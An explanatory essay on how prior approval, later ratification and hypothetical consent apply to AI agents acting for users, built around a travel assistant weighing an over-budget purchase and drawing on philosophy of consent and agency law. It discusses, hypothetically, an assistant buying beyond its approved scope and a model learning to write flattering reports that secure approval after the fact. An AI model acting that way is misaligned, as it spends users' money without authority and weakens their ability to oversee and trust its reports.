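# Prior approval, later ratification and hypothetical consent as standards for AI actions

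## What it means to act with prior approval, later ratification or hypothetical consent

Many actions are permissible only if the person they affect agrees to them. A broker, for example, may sell a client's shares on the client's instruction but not on a whim. Assistants, lawyers and doctors have long worked under similar rules, and AI agents now raise the same question of consent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) with other components so that it can operate external tools. Such a system can buy, send and delete things while its principal, the person it acts for, is busy, asleep or out of reach.

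Three standards describe when the principal's endorsement makes an action acceptable. Under prior approval, the principal says yes before the action. Under later ratification, the principal learns of an action the agent took without approval and affirms it. Under hypothetical consent, the principal never says yes but would have under certain conditions, such as being awake to answer. These standards often produce the same verdict, but in difficult cases they produce different ones, or none in time.

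Suppose a user tells an AI travel assistant, which has access to a payment card, to book a flight for under $800. The assistant finds a suitable flight, but the last seat costs $900 and is nonrefundable. The user is on another plane and can't be reached for five hours, and the seat will probably sell before then. Should the assistant buy it?

### What a yes is a yes to

One party consents to another's doing something "under a certain description", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it, so a man may agree to a doctor's touch as part of a cancer exam and to nothing beyond that. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that people consent to specific propositions, and that their consent does not transfer even to closely related ones. Agreeing to "a flight for under $800" is therefore different from agreeing to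 "the cheapest flight left", even when both phrases describe the same seat.

A definition of each standard has to fix that description, and also who endorses it, when, and knowing what.

| Standard | Who endorses | What they endorse | When | With what knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The principal, in fact | One act, or a class of acts, as the principal understood it | Before the act | What the principal knew when saying yes |
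| Later ratification | The principal, in fact | The act as the agent actually carried it out | After the act | What the principal has since learned, often including the outcome |
| Hypothetical consent | Nobody, in fact | The act as someone would have put it to the principal | At an imagined time | Whatever the stated conditions supply |

Actual consent must meet further conditions to be binding. A. John Simmons lists five in *Consent* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy: the person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent and act voluntarily, and what they agree to must be acceptable in itself. For example, if the assistant has misled a user about the baggage fee, the user has not really approved the fare.

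### Approving one act or a scope

An approval can cover a single act or a whole class of them. Its scope is the actions, costs and side effects it covers. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, provides for both kinds of approval. A user who is present sees the finished checkout, with the actual goods and price, and approves it. A user who will be away approves constraints instead, and the agent may complete a purchase that fits them. An example in AP2's documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. Before completing a sale, the merchant must check it against every constraint and return an error if one fails, as it would for a $900 ticket under an $800 cap.

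Single-act approval leaves less room for misreading, but it needs the user there every time, and people who face many requests stop reading them closely (researchers call this approval fatigue). Scope approval lets the user leave, but the AI then has to interpret the instruction. "$800" could mean "I cannot spend more than this", in which case the user has in effect said no to the $900 seat, or "flights there cost about this much", in which case the user has said nothing about it. Prior approval requires a yes, so buying the seat fails that standard on either reading, but the difference matters a good deal to the other two standards.

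The card's own limit, which might be $5,000, does not widen the scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Knowing the user's tastes does not widen the scope either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) states that "user preference is not task authorization", so knowing that a traveller loves window seats does not authorize an agent to buy one.

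The scope of an approval also has to cover what the agent does while carrying out the task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of thirty experts, describes an agent that gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. Similarly, a travel assistant that tries four airlines may leave a passport number with each, and the $800 instruction doesn't cover that.

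### Ratification arrives too late to guide the choice

Suppose the assistant buys the seat. Five hours later the user lands, reads that the assistant spent $100 over the cap on a nonrefundable ticket, and replies, "Fine, I'd rather have the seat." This is later ratification, which has to be informed. If the assistant had written only "Your flight is booked!", a thumbs-up would have ratified the booking but not the overspend.

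In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), the philosopher Eric Chwang defends the moral force of consent after the fact, which he locates in an attitude of not minding, where the person gives up any claim to compensation. Being pleased with the result is not quite enough. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river when neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of the result and still want compensation. Likewise, the user can be glad of the seat and still want the extra $100 back.

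When the assistant has to choose, though, the user has not yet ratified anything, and may never do so, since they might lose the phone or, in the example philosophers favour, be struck by lightning. The assistant can only predict whether the user will approve. Chwang accepts this. If an act is judged by the evidence available at the time, he writes, then moral authority comes from "the justified expectation of consent". He adds that prior consent is in the same position, because someone can also be wrong about whether a patient agreed yesterday. This is a fair point, and a false record of approval could fool software too. But a past approval leaves a record that a third party can check, while nobody can check in advance what a passenger will say on landing. Chwang himself allows that later consent may often be the less certain of the two.

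So ratification can judge an act but cannot by itself guide one. The literature on consent mostly takes the backward view, as a court does in ruling on a violation, according to Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*; an agent at work also needs the forward view, to decide when to obtain consent and when to act on it. (Agency law, the law of people who act for others, has a detailed doctrine of ratification, and that too operates after the fact.)

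A forecast of approval can guide an AI's actions, and much of AI development teaches models to make such forecasts. In training by human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. An AI's overseer is the person or process whose judgement guides or trains it. The model learns roughly what its overseer tends to like on seeing it, and could become very good at predicting this without learning to wait for permission. Waiting has more to do with corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers and not to interfere with them. Researchers have tried to model corrigibility mathematically.

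### Hypothetical consent has a blank to fill in

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) opens with an unconscious patient in an emergency room who needs a blood transfusion. She cannot agree to it, but surely she would have if she had been conscious. The paper adds two other cases: a citizen who would have accepted the state's authority if he had been rational, and a walker who would have agreed to being held back if he had known that the bridge ahead was unstable. Each case depends on a different condition, so saying that someone "would have consented" means little without stating the condition.

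For the flight, hypothetical consent could mean that the user would have agreed if a message had got through with the facts the assistant now has, if they had known how the whole trip would turn out, or if they had been more sensible with money. Only the first can stand in for asking. Simmons similarly distinguishes ideal consent (what a fully rational person would accept), counterfactual consent (what a real person could or would have accepted if pressed) and dispositional consent (what a real person would have accepted if able). He thinks only dispositional consent can justify an arrangement by consent, while appeals to the other two are arguments that the arrangement is good or acceptable. The user in the air was unable to answer, but a user at a desk with the phone on can, so guessing that person's reply is no substitute for asking.

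Even with the condition fixed, whether hypothetical consent covers the $900 seat depends on the user. Someone flying to a job interview tomorrow morning would probably have said yes, but someone who was visiting a cousin and could as easily go next week would probably have said no. An assistant that does not know the purpose of the trip has little basis for predicting the answer.

Implied consent, which is easy to mistake for hypothetical consent, is actual consent that a person expresses by conduct or context instead of words. A patient who sees a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has consented, by a convention that both of them understand. A passenger asleep on a train at the last stop has expressed nothing. It still seems fine to tap the passenger on the shoulder, on the thought that they would have agreed, but that is hypothetical consent (Enoch credits the example to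 Tom Dougherty). In the flight case, implied consent might exist if the assistant had gone $100 over on six earlier trips and reported it every time, and the user had kept giving the same instruction without complaint. The claim that most travellers would pay the extra hundred does not establish implied consent, because it is not about anything this user did.

Bell observes in *Graduated consent in contract and tort law* that people give express consent more respect than implied consent, and implied consent more than hypothetical consent. Software can make these kinds of consent harder to tell apart. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, five predict all the rules from context, such as the user's request, instead of having the user set them. Some of those predictions will match implied consent, since a request to book a flight plainly involves paying for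 it. The rest rely on hypothetical consent, with the system guessing what the user would have allowed, and in a log they could look just like permissions that somebody gave.

### Two predictions that come apart

Predicting what the user will say on landing differs from working out what the user would have said beforehand, because events in between can change the answer. Suppose the user would gladly have paid $900 to reach the interview, but the company cancels it while the plane is in the air. The user lands to find a useless ticket. Or suppose the user would have refused the purchase, but a storm then grounds every other flight and the user is delighted to have the ticket. An assistant with a good weather forecast might even predict that reaction.

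Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, describes a case that is harder to dismiss. A surgeon about to repair a patient's broken nose offers some cosmetic work as well, and the patient clearly declines. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether people will be happy with their results, does the work anyway. The patient wakes up and loves the nose. He may even say that he would have consented had he known how it would look. Sun concludes that the surgeon seriously wronged him, even though the prediction was right. Her argument concerns bodies, and she thinks the norms for property probably differ, so her conclusion does not directly apply to an airfare. The patient's claim that he would have consented depends on his having seen the result, so it is later approval phrased as a claim about earlier consent.

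Acting can also change whether the user approves afterwards, whereas prior approval is given before the action can influence it. Once the $900 is gone, the user is choosing between using the seat and leaving it empty, and saying "fine" costs nothing more. The assistant also writes the message that reports the purchase. Chwang discusses the extreme case of a scientist who brainwashes people into consenting afterwards, and rejects consent produced by bypassing a person's reasoning. A cheerful summary of an overspend is much milder than brainwashing, but a model whose training rewarded favourable replies could learn to write one.

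### A refundable fare, an earlier refusal, somebody else's money

If the airline refunds the ticket in full within a day, a wrong forecast does less harm, though the assistant still lacks prior approval unless the original scope included holding refundable seats. Suppose the assistant estimates an 80 percent chance that the user would say yes. With the non-refundable fare, one time in five a user loses $900 they did not want to spend. With the refundable fare, that user cancels and loses a few minutes. The hypothetical question also gets easier, because many people who would balk at "Shall I spend $900?" would say yes to "Shall I hold the seat until you land?" Sun makes a parallel point about shoppers, who need to think less about a sweater from a store that takes returns than about one from a store where all sales are final. If the assistant reports the purchase while the refund is still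 available, the user's reply on landing is close to ordinary prior approval, because the user can still decide whether to buy the ticket.

Suppose the fare is non-refundable again, and that last spring the assistant offered this user a $900 seat against the same cap and the user said no. The effect on today's purchase depends on what the user refused. If the user said "Never go over my limit," that is a standing instruction, and it rules the purchase out. If the user said "Not for this trip," the refusal covered only that purchase, and today's seat is merely unapproved, as it was before. Even the narrower refusal is evidence about hypothetical consent. Enoch compares his unconscious patient with a second one, a Christian Scientist whose religious commitments forbid the transfusion. Neither has said anything in the emergency room, and the transfusion would do both the same good. Enoch is sure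 that there is some moral difference between them but unsure whether it is enough to forbid the second transfusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one possible ground for presuming a patient's consent is that most people would agree and nothing special suggests that this patient would not. An earlier refusal does suggest that, so the assistant can no longer reason from what most travellers want. The user can still ratify the purchase on landing, but the assistant has less reason to expect it.

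In the final case, the assistant charges the ticket to an employer's card with a company limit of $800. People can consent only to what is theirs to permit, and Enoch notes that the power to let others use property belongs to its owner. The user can agree to take the flight, but the employer must agree to pay for it or have already given the user authority to exceed the limit. Otherwise, the user's consent does not authorize the charge, whether it comes before the purchase, comes after it or is hypothetical. In Singh's example, an agent that posts a group photo for a user named Alice needs her friends' agreement as well as hers. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who never dealt with the agent. The answer is easier with the company card, and although the user is in the air, the assistant may well be able to reach the employer's travel desk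 and ask.

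## Philosophical arguments about hypothetical consent and later endorsement

When an employer gives a traveller permission to charge $900 to the company card, a charge that would have wronged the company no longer does, even though nothing else about the trip has changed. Philosophers use the term "normative power" for the ability to change rights and duties just by choosing to. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. By saying yes, the owner releases the borrower from a duty not to take it. The borrower might still act badly, perhaps because the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car all week, but does not wrong the owner as a thief would.

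A power has no effect until someone exercises it, and philosophers disagree about what exercising it requires. On the mental state view, the owner consents by inwardly waiving the claim to the car. On the behavioural view, the owner must also communicate this, or at least try to. Renzo argues that communication isn't necessary. He imagines a father watching on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car. The father can't reach his son but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently agrees to the taking. Renzo thinks this is real consent, though he admits that not everyone will share the intuition. His view still requires the father to actually agree in his mind. If the father had been asleep, he would not have consented on either view, even if he would have agreed had he been watching.

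The son does not know that his father agreed. Renzo calls consent defective when the person relying on it is not responding to what the other person actually wants, and he thinks whoever relied on it still owes something, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation. His reason is that consent lets one person control how others may treat her and gives the other person a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. So on Renzo's view, someone who takes something without knowing he has permission is still in a worse position than someone who knows.

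### Two objections to hypothetical consent

If consent works only when someone exercises it, it is hard to see what consent that nobody gave could do. Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weak version of a real one. Enoch applies the objection to consent with two comparisons. Water that would have been available in other circumstances does not help a thirsty person, and a runner does not get the medal for a race she would have won.

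The other objection is that hypothetical consent is idle even where it seems to matter. Take Enoch's unconscious patient. Why would she have agreed to the transfusion? Presumably she wants to go on living, fears death, and has people and projects that she cares about. Those already look like good enough reasons to give her the blood. Enoch calls the precise version the transitivity argument, and for the patient it runs as follows:

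1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would have consented.
2. She would have consented in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

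The objector grants the first premise, which is the claim under attack, to show that it undermines itself. Someone who rejects the second premise has to hold that the patient would have consented in virtue of nothing. Enoch finds that implausible, since we pick conditions such as being awake or informed because they make people more sensitive to the relevant considerations. The third premise is more open to doubt. "In virtue of" might mean different things in the first two premises, for example if the patient would have agreed out of some silly motive that caused her consent without counting in favour of the transfusion. The inference then fails, but only in cases like that. When a theorist asks what a citizen would accept if he were rational, the citizen's reasons are supposed to be good ones, so "in virtue of" has the same meaning in both premises.

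A defender of hypothetical consent could make the weaker claim that it is only evidence that an act is right. A Christian who asks "What would Jesus do?" need not think that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Likewise, the fact that the patient would have agreed to the transfusion may only be a sign that it is a good idea. Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent is sometimes only evidence, but thinks it is more than that in the hospital case.

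Together, the two objections form a dilemma for hypothetical consent. Enoch borrows Jeremy Waldron's distinction between theories on which consent matters because it engages a person's will and those on which it matters because it shows what she has reason to accept. If consent matters because it engages her will, Dworkin's objection applies, since she has not willed anything. If it matters because it shows her reasons, we can appeal to those reasons directly.

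### Enoch's reply

Enoch accepts the transitivity argument up to step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Suppose that a substance has some effect in a cell because it dissolves in water, and that any of three physical structures would make it dissolve. The substance has one of the three, but the chemical explanation, that it dissolves in water, is still better than the physical one, because either of the other structures would have had the same effect.

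The patient might have agreed out of fear of death, blind obedience to doctors, love of life, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed in all of these cases, and only because she would have agreed, then that shared fact explains why the doctor may proceed. We already treat actual consent this way. A borrower with the owner's permission doesn't usually have to ask why the owner gave it. Enoch adds that the patient's reasons can differ from the doctor's. Her reason might be love of life, while what permits the doctor to act may simply be that she would have agreed.

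This reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To show that it does, Enoch has to answer Dworkin, which he does by asking what actual consent is for. We want water to quench thirst, and hypothetical water cannot do that. Enoch argues that actual consent serves two different concerns, both called autonomy.

One of them is sovereignty, which means having the last word. Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner. If she still refuses after he explains that he understands the risk, that it's his body, and that he wants the salt, she violates his autonomy, even though eating less salt wouldn't conflict with his deepest values. The other concern is nonalienation, which means living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. Enoch isolates this concern by comparing two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion,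 the Christian Scientist already mentioned and someone terrified of needles. He thinks that the doctor may treat the needle-phobic patient, and that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling.

Asking whether each patient would have consented cannot explain that difference, because both would have refused. Asking what they would want if they were rational doesn't help either, since we can stipulate that rationality would cure the phobia and end the faith. Enoch also considers how the patients will feel afterwards. The needle-phobic patient will probably wake up relieved, but the Christian Scientist might be happy too, if her religion forbids accepting the transfusion but doesn't regard survival as bad. The difference between them would remain. Enoch suggests that depth explains it. The phobic patient would gladly be rid of his fear, whereas the Christian Scientist wants to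 refuse, wants to keep that desire, and sees it as part of who she is, so treating her is "an assault on the self".

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. Once someone has made a decision that is theirs to make, what they would have decided in other conditions is irrelevant. He thinks this is why no hypothetical consent can make sex permissible when a person has refused it, and why a dictatorship that suited all its subjects' deepest values would still be a dictatorship.

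A critic can object that deep commitments now settle these cases on their own, so hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch replies with the case of a weak-willed Christian Scientist who believes as firmly as anyone but would have given in and asked for blood if he had been awake. His commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical consent counts for it. Enoch finds the case unclear, but it does seem different from the cases of a steadfast believer and a patient with no such beliefs, which suggests that both factors matter. A more practical worry is that the theory allows one person to classify another's predictable "no" as superficial. Enoch acknowledges this danger when the state does the classifying, but leaves it as a question for politics. The danger seems just as serious with a doctor, or anyone else who would find it convenient to classify a refusal as superficial.

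### Awake, informed, rational

The unconscious patient is the easiest case for this theory. Asking what she would say if she were awake leaves her values alone, and she has made no decision for the doctor to override. (Hospitals have detailed rules for such patients.)

The unstable bridge is a harder case, and Enoch does not return to it after drawing his distinction. The walker is awake and has decided to cross. He shares no language with the person who grabs him, and an interpreter will take time to arrive. If Enoch's daughter may not withhold the salt, why may a stranger hold the walker back? One answer is that Enoch knows about the salt, whereas the walker has decided to cross a bridge he wrongly believes is sound. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* finds much the same thought in John Stuart Mill, the source of the example: the walker's ignorance justifies restraining him temporarily,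 and only when there is no time to warn him. If the interpreter arrives and the walker still wants to cross after hearing about the danger, he has decided the question that the stranger was guessing about, and nobody can still appeal to what an informed walker would choose.

Rationality is a more troublesome condition because being rational may mean having different values, whereas being awake or knowing about the bridge only lets a person apply the values he has. Enoch suspects that when we ask what someone would accept if he were rational, we are "already asking about the reasons for consent" and not about the consent. If so, the transitivity argument is hard to resist. He makes an exception for a thin notion of rationality, which only requires a person to choose effective means to his own ends. Some proposals for AI systems make the problem worse by asking what a fully idealised person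 would accept, because the more idealised the imagined person is, the less the answer depends on the real one.

Even a modest condition for hypothetical consent can be ambiguous. Enoch describes an example from an unpublished manuscript by Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would happily lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. He would have consented to lending the book, but not to your helping yourself, which is what you are about to do. Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser would want done to the colleague as he actually is, which here means without his having agreed. This seems right, and it makes hypothetical consent harder to establish than it first appears, because asking only whether someone would say yes leaves out the fact that nobody asked them.

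### Estlund's normative consent

David Estlund makes hypothetical consent depend on what people have a moral duty to consent to. Frank's *Against Normative Consent* explains his reasoning. Everyone agrees that some consent is void, such as consent given under duress, and Estlund asks why a refusal can't be void too. If someone needs urgent medical help and your car is the only way to get it, you may have a duty to lend the car. Estlund holds that people who have a duty to consent to an authority are bound as if they had consented, even if they wrongly refuse. He applies this to the state, which could then have authority over citizens who never consented to anything.

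Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to the transitivity argument, since whatever makes it wrong to refuse consent may also ground the authority directly. Estlund's defenders can answer that a duty to consent can rest on deeper facts and still help explain the authority, just as a fallen fence can explain why a cow escaped even though a storm explains why the fence fell.

Frank argues that a duty to consent is pointless if the underlying duty already specifies what you must do. For example, you have a duty not to kill your neighbour for pleasure, so a further duty to consent to not killing him would add nothing. If the underlying duty is looser, you do have to consent to something, but you can choose what. If you have agreed to lend each neighbour some garden tool once a month, you could offer the rake and keep the hedge trimmer. Similarly, either citizens already have a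 duty to obey the law and consent adds nothing, or they have a vaguer duty that they could satisfy without agreeing to obey. Estlund's best reply is probably one that Frank himself reports, that a promise to obey has value beyond the duty to obey because it assures other people. But hypothetical consent doesn't provide this assurance, because nobody has actually made the promise.

Many refusals are also binding even when it is wrong to refuse. For example, a person's refusal to have sex is binding even if they refuse out of spite. Estlund therefore needs to explain which wrongful refusals are not binding. Until there is such an explanation, the claim that someone ought to have agreed gives little justification for acting as though they had.

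### Consent that comes afterwards

Later endorsement avoids Ronald Dworkin's objection because someone eventually gives actual approval. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin described a parent who restricts a child as making a wager that the child will come to see the restriction as wise. He called what the parent counts on "future-oriented consent".

Carter (1977) developed this idea in *Justifying Paternalism*. She defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone primarily for that person's own welfare, and she tries to justify such acts by that person's consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, sets out her conditions to criticise them. The subject may consent explicitly beforehand, as when two friends agree to stop each other from driving drunk. Alternatively, the subject may afterwards consent explicitly, or be disposed to consent if asked or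 on learning some relevant fact. Carter excludes consent produced by the intervention itself, as in brainwashing.

The clause about dispositions allows Carter's theory to cover cases in which the subject never says anything. But someone who is never told the facts, and would agree if she were, has given only hypothetical consent. Carter's theory therefore has some of the problems that actual consent was supposed to avoid.

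Van De Veer's best-known objection is that people have their rights until they give them up, so a decision on Friday cannot remove a right that someone infringed on Monday. Chwang replies that the present often depends on the future in harmless ways. For example, a bank can be right to lend money today because the borrower will repay it next year. This comparison helps less than Chwang suggests. The bank has to act on a forecast and loses its own money if the forecast is wrong, whereas someone who restrains another person on a forecast of later approval mostly risks that person's liberty.

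Chwang could give a simpler answer using his own account of consent as not minding. A graduate student once cited an unpublished draft of his and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to see it cited, but he didn't mind, and he told the student so. His later consent is easy to explain if it only ended a complaint he could have made. That leaves open whether it also made the citation permissible at the time.

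Chwang's general strategy is to show that prior consent shares every flaw of later consent. Critics say that adults idealize their schooldays in retrospect, and Chwang answers that people idealize the future too. Tziporah Kasachkoff asks what happens if someone is grateful for an intervention and then, years later, comes to regret it. Chwang replies that people also waver beforehand, and that nobody has a simple rule for which moment counts. Joel Feinberg favours the decision that the person made most voluntarily. But Chwang imagines a creature that happily wears a red hat all its life, except for one lucid period of five minutes in which it declares the hat demeaning and forbids it for good. He doesn't know whether the creature should be allowed to keep wearing the hat.

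These parallels show that later consent is not uniquely defective, but they leave out control. A person who changes her mind before the act can still stop it, which she cannot do afterwards. In Enoch's terms, sovereignty requires having the say while the decision is still open.

This gap is most obvious with sex, where critics imagine a man who ignores a refusal because his partners always approve afterwards. Chwang first suggests that the man was "arguably" permitted to go ahead if the woman truly did not mind afterwards, which few readers will accept. He then offers a better reply, that in sexual matters a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at any other time, including the day before. Enoch's account explains why, since what matters most in sexual matters is that each person has the final say. But it also suggests that the same rule covers any other decision that belongs to one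 person and that she has already made.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will later approve of, but expecting to be glad of a choice does not always show that one should make it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. That inference seems sensible. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can similarly predict that she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited, but it does not follow that she should have a baby now.

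Harman denies that the teenager's later attitude will be confused. A mother can recognise that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably be glad that this child exists. So the fault in the reasoning must lie in the step from the later attitude to the earlier choice. Harman calls the principle behind that step Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something to be true now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

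A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If I know that tomorrow I will reasonably believe something and be at least as well informed as I am today, I should treat my future self as an expert. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter does not change, but what it is reasonable to want can change because it depends partly on whom we love. Before she conceives, the teenager has no child to love, so she does not yet have the reason she will have as a mother.

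Harman's other main example is more contentious. The parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether to get him a cochlear implant, a surgical device that would let him hear. They foresee that if they decline, his deafness will shape his character and friendships, and he and they will be glad of the choice. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable but that they should choose the implant anyway, because she believes that being deaf is worse than hearing. Many deaf people reject that belief. Her case against Reflection for Desires doesn't depend on it, since the example of the teenager is enough to refute that principle, but she does need it for a bolder conclusion, that one can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way one ought to care about. The teenager example can't establish that, because her early pregnancy was at least good for the child she has.

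In several of these cases the person will be glad whichever way she chooses. If the teenager waits, she will love the child she has at twenty-five and be glad that she waited, so her gladness would support either choice. Harman uses the example of Mary to argue that choosing the option one would be more glad about can lead to the worse decision. Mary has four children and is barely coping, and a fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If she has the baby, she will adore it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will feel mild satisfaction at having been sensible.

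Harman thinks future gladness is usually good evidence that a choice is the better one, since that is usually what makes us glad of it. This evidence can be defeated if the gladness will be unreasonable (she imagines a drug that makes people content with ruinous choices), if it will rest on misleading information, or if it will come from attachment to someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Even when nothing defeats it, future gladness is only evidence, and on her view our later approval never has to be what makes a choice right.

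A defender could propose a stronger test, which requires that the person would be glad to have acted and would regret not acting. Harman's cases don't refute this test, and she leaves open whether it works. She suspects that it fails if some reasonable aversions work the way love does, but turn people against a choice that was in fact the best one.

### When the act changes the person who approves

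Harman also imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She currently likes her tendency to challenge authority and does not mind what others would call her laziness. The army would make her tougher and more obedient, and would make her value both traits. She would then be glad she had joined, but she would be judging by values that joining had given her.

The question becomes one of consent when somebody else makes the choice. Suppose a man has told his brother that he will never enlist, and the brother forges his signature on the enlistment papers. Two years later, the man says he's glad and bears no grudge. Does his approval justify what his brother did?

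Carter's rule against counting approval that the intervention produced seems to apply here, since the soldier would not have come to approve without the army. But the rule excludes too much. Chwang credits Haley Richmond with the observation that ordinary parents both restrict their children and instil the values by which those children later approve of the restrictions. If approval formed this way never counts, hardly anyone can validly endorse their own upbringing. Chwang's own rule is narrower and excludes approval that bypasses a person's reason, though he concedes that he hasn't worked out exactly where the line falls. Army training falls short of brainwashing, and the soldier has made friends, found out what he can do and thought about it, so his approval counts under Chwang's rule.

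How deeply a person identifies with a value does not settle the matter either. The soldier identifies with discipline as wholeheartedly as the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith, but before the forgery he identified just as wholeheartedly with doing as he pleased. The walker at the bridge, by contrast, approves of the restraint because he has learned something about the planks. His values have not changed since that morning, and they would have led him to agree then if someone had told him about the planks. The soldier had refused to enlist, and no fact that the brother could have mentioned would have persuaded him.

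The literature on adaptive preferences deals with a related problem, in which people's wants change to fit their circumstances. The standard example is the fox that stops wanting grapes when it finds that it cannot reach them. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, suggests that such preferences may be formed for the wrong kind of reason, since being out of reach doesn't make grapes sour. But everyone adjusts to what is possible, and he argues that the only adaptive preferences that fall short of autonomy are those that injustice has helped to cause. His example of someone who missed this is Mill, who condemned Mormon polygamy but denied that the state could intervene, because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill should have asked how the women came to want this.

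This amends the earlier theory, because a deep commitment is no longer enough. It can also be used to judge the soldier's approval, which grew out of a wrong his brother did him, though this is a stretch because Enoch mainly has oppressive social arrangements in mind. But the test works only if we can tell that the act was unjust without relying on the approval. We usually can with oppression, and we can with the forgery because the man had earlier refused. Suppose instead that he had never said anything about the army, and that the only possible complaint was that nobody asked him. Then whether the act was unjust depends on whether his approval counts, which in turn depends on whether the act was unjust.

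Telling contented people that their contentment is a symptom also risks insulting them. Harman notes that Elizabeth Barnes has criticised philosophers who treat deaf people's satisfaction with their lives as sour grapes. Enoch calls his political conclusions tentative, partly out of concern for sovereignty, since finding that injustice has shaped a woman's preferences does not give anyone else the right to make her decisions.

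Harman's approach avoids the insult because it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. The soldier can be right to be glad of his life, and he can forgive his brother and give up any claim against him. None of this shows that the brother was entitled to sign, because the soldier's reasons for being glad did not exist until he had been in the army.

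## Agency law on authority, ratification and acting without instructions

Courts use the law of agency to decide whether one person's act counts as another's, for example when an employee orders goods that the employer never asked for. An "agent" is a person, such as a broker or a lawyer, who acts for someone else, the "principal", and under the principal's control. In the United States most of these rules come from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises them in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts often follow although it is not a statute.

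### Actual authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wishes her to act as she does, and that belief fits what the principal has communicated to her in words or by conduct.

Section 2.02 covers how an agent should read an instruction. If she knows what the principal meant by a phrase, she should follow that meaning. If she doesn't, she should read it as a reasonable person in her position would, given the circumstances and her duty to the principal. Her authority also extends to acts that are "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a law school text, gives the example of a driver told to take a package across the country, who may buy petrol at the principal's expense even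 though the instructions didn't mention it.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe a harder case in which an employer hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it overnight by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of any direction about cost. Prior approval in agency law therefore already involves a good deal of interpretation, because the employer approved the delivery but only the assistant considered which carrier to use. The employer cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the postal service was cheaper, because authority depends on what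 the assistant could reasonably believe at the time.

An agent's interpretation has to start from something its own principal said or did. In one of Open Casebook's examples, the owner of a bike shop gives an assistant $5 for a cup of coffee, and the assistant orders a $12,000 espresso machine on the shop's account. In another, the assistant reads in a trade magazine that bike shop owners typically want their assistants to get them coffee, and buys the owner a $5 cup on credit. The assistant probably lacks authority in both cases. Ordering the espresso machine is not a reasonable reading of the request, and in the second case the assistant's belief comes from a magazine article rather than from the owner. Even if the magazine is right and this owner would have welcomed the coffee, that is hypothetical consent, which does not establish actual authority.

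A long record of approvals for one kind of act may not authorize another kind either. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), which Open Casebook reprints, a son had signed medical forms for his elderly mother for ten years, always on her instructions. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers without reading them or discussing them with her. One of the papers was an agreement to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court, and a line at the top stated that signing it was not a condition of admission. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had authority to sign the papers required for her admission, but not the optional arbitration agreement.

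A human assistant who bought the $900 seat would have trouble showing actual authority, since the price was the one thing the user had specified. Six earlier overspends that the user knew about and accepted would help, because under a comment to section 2.02 the principal's past acquiescence in similar acts is relevant.

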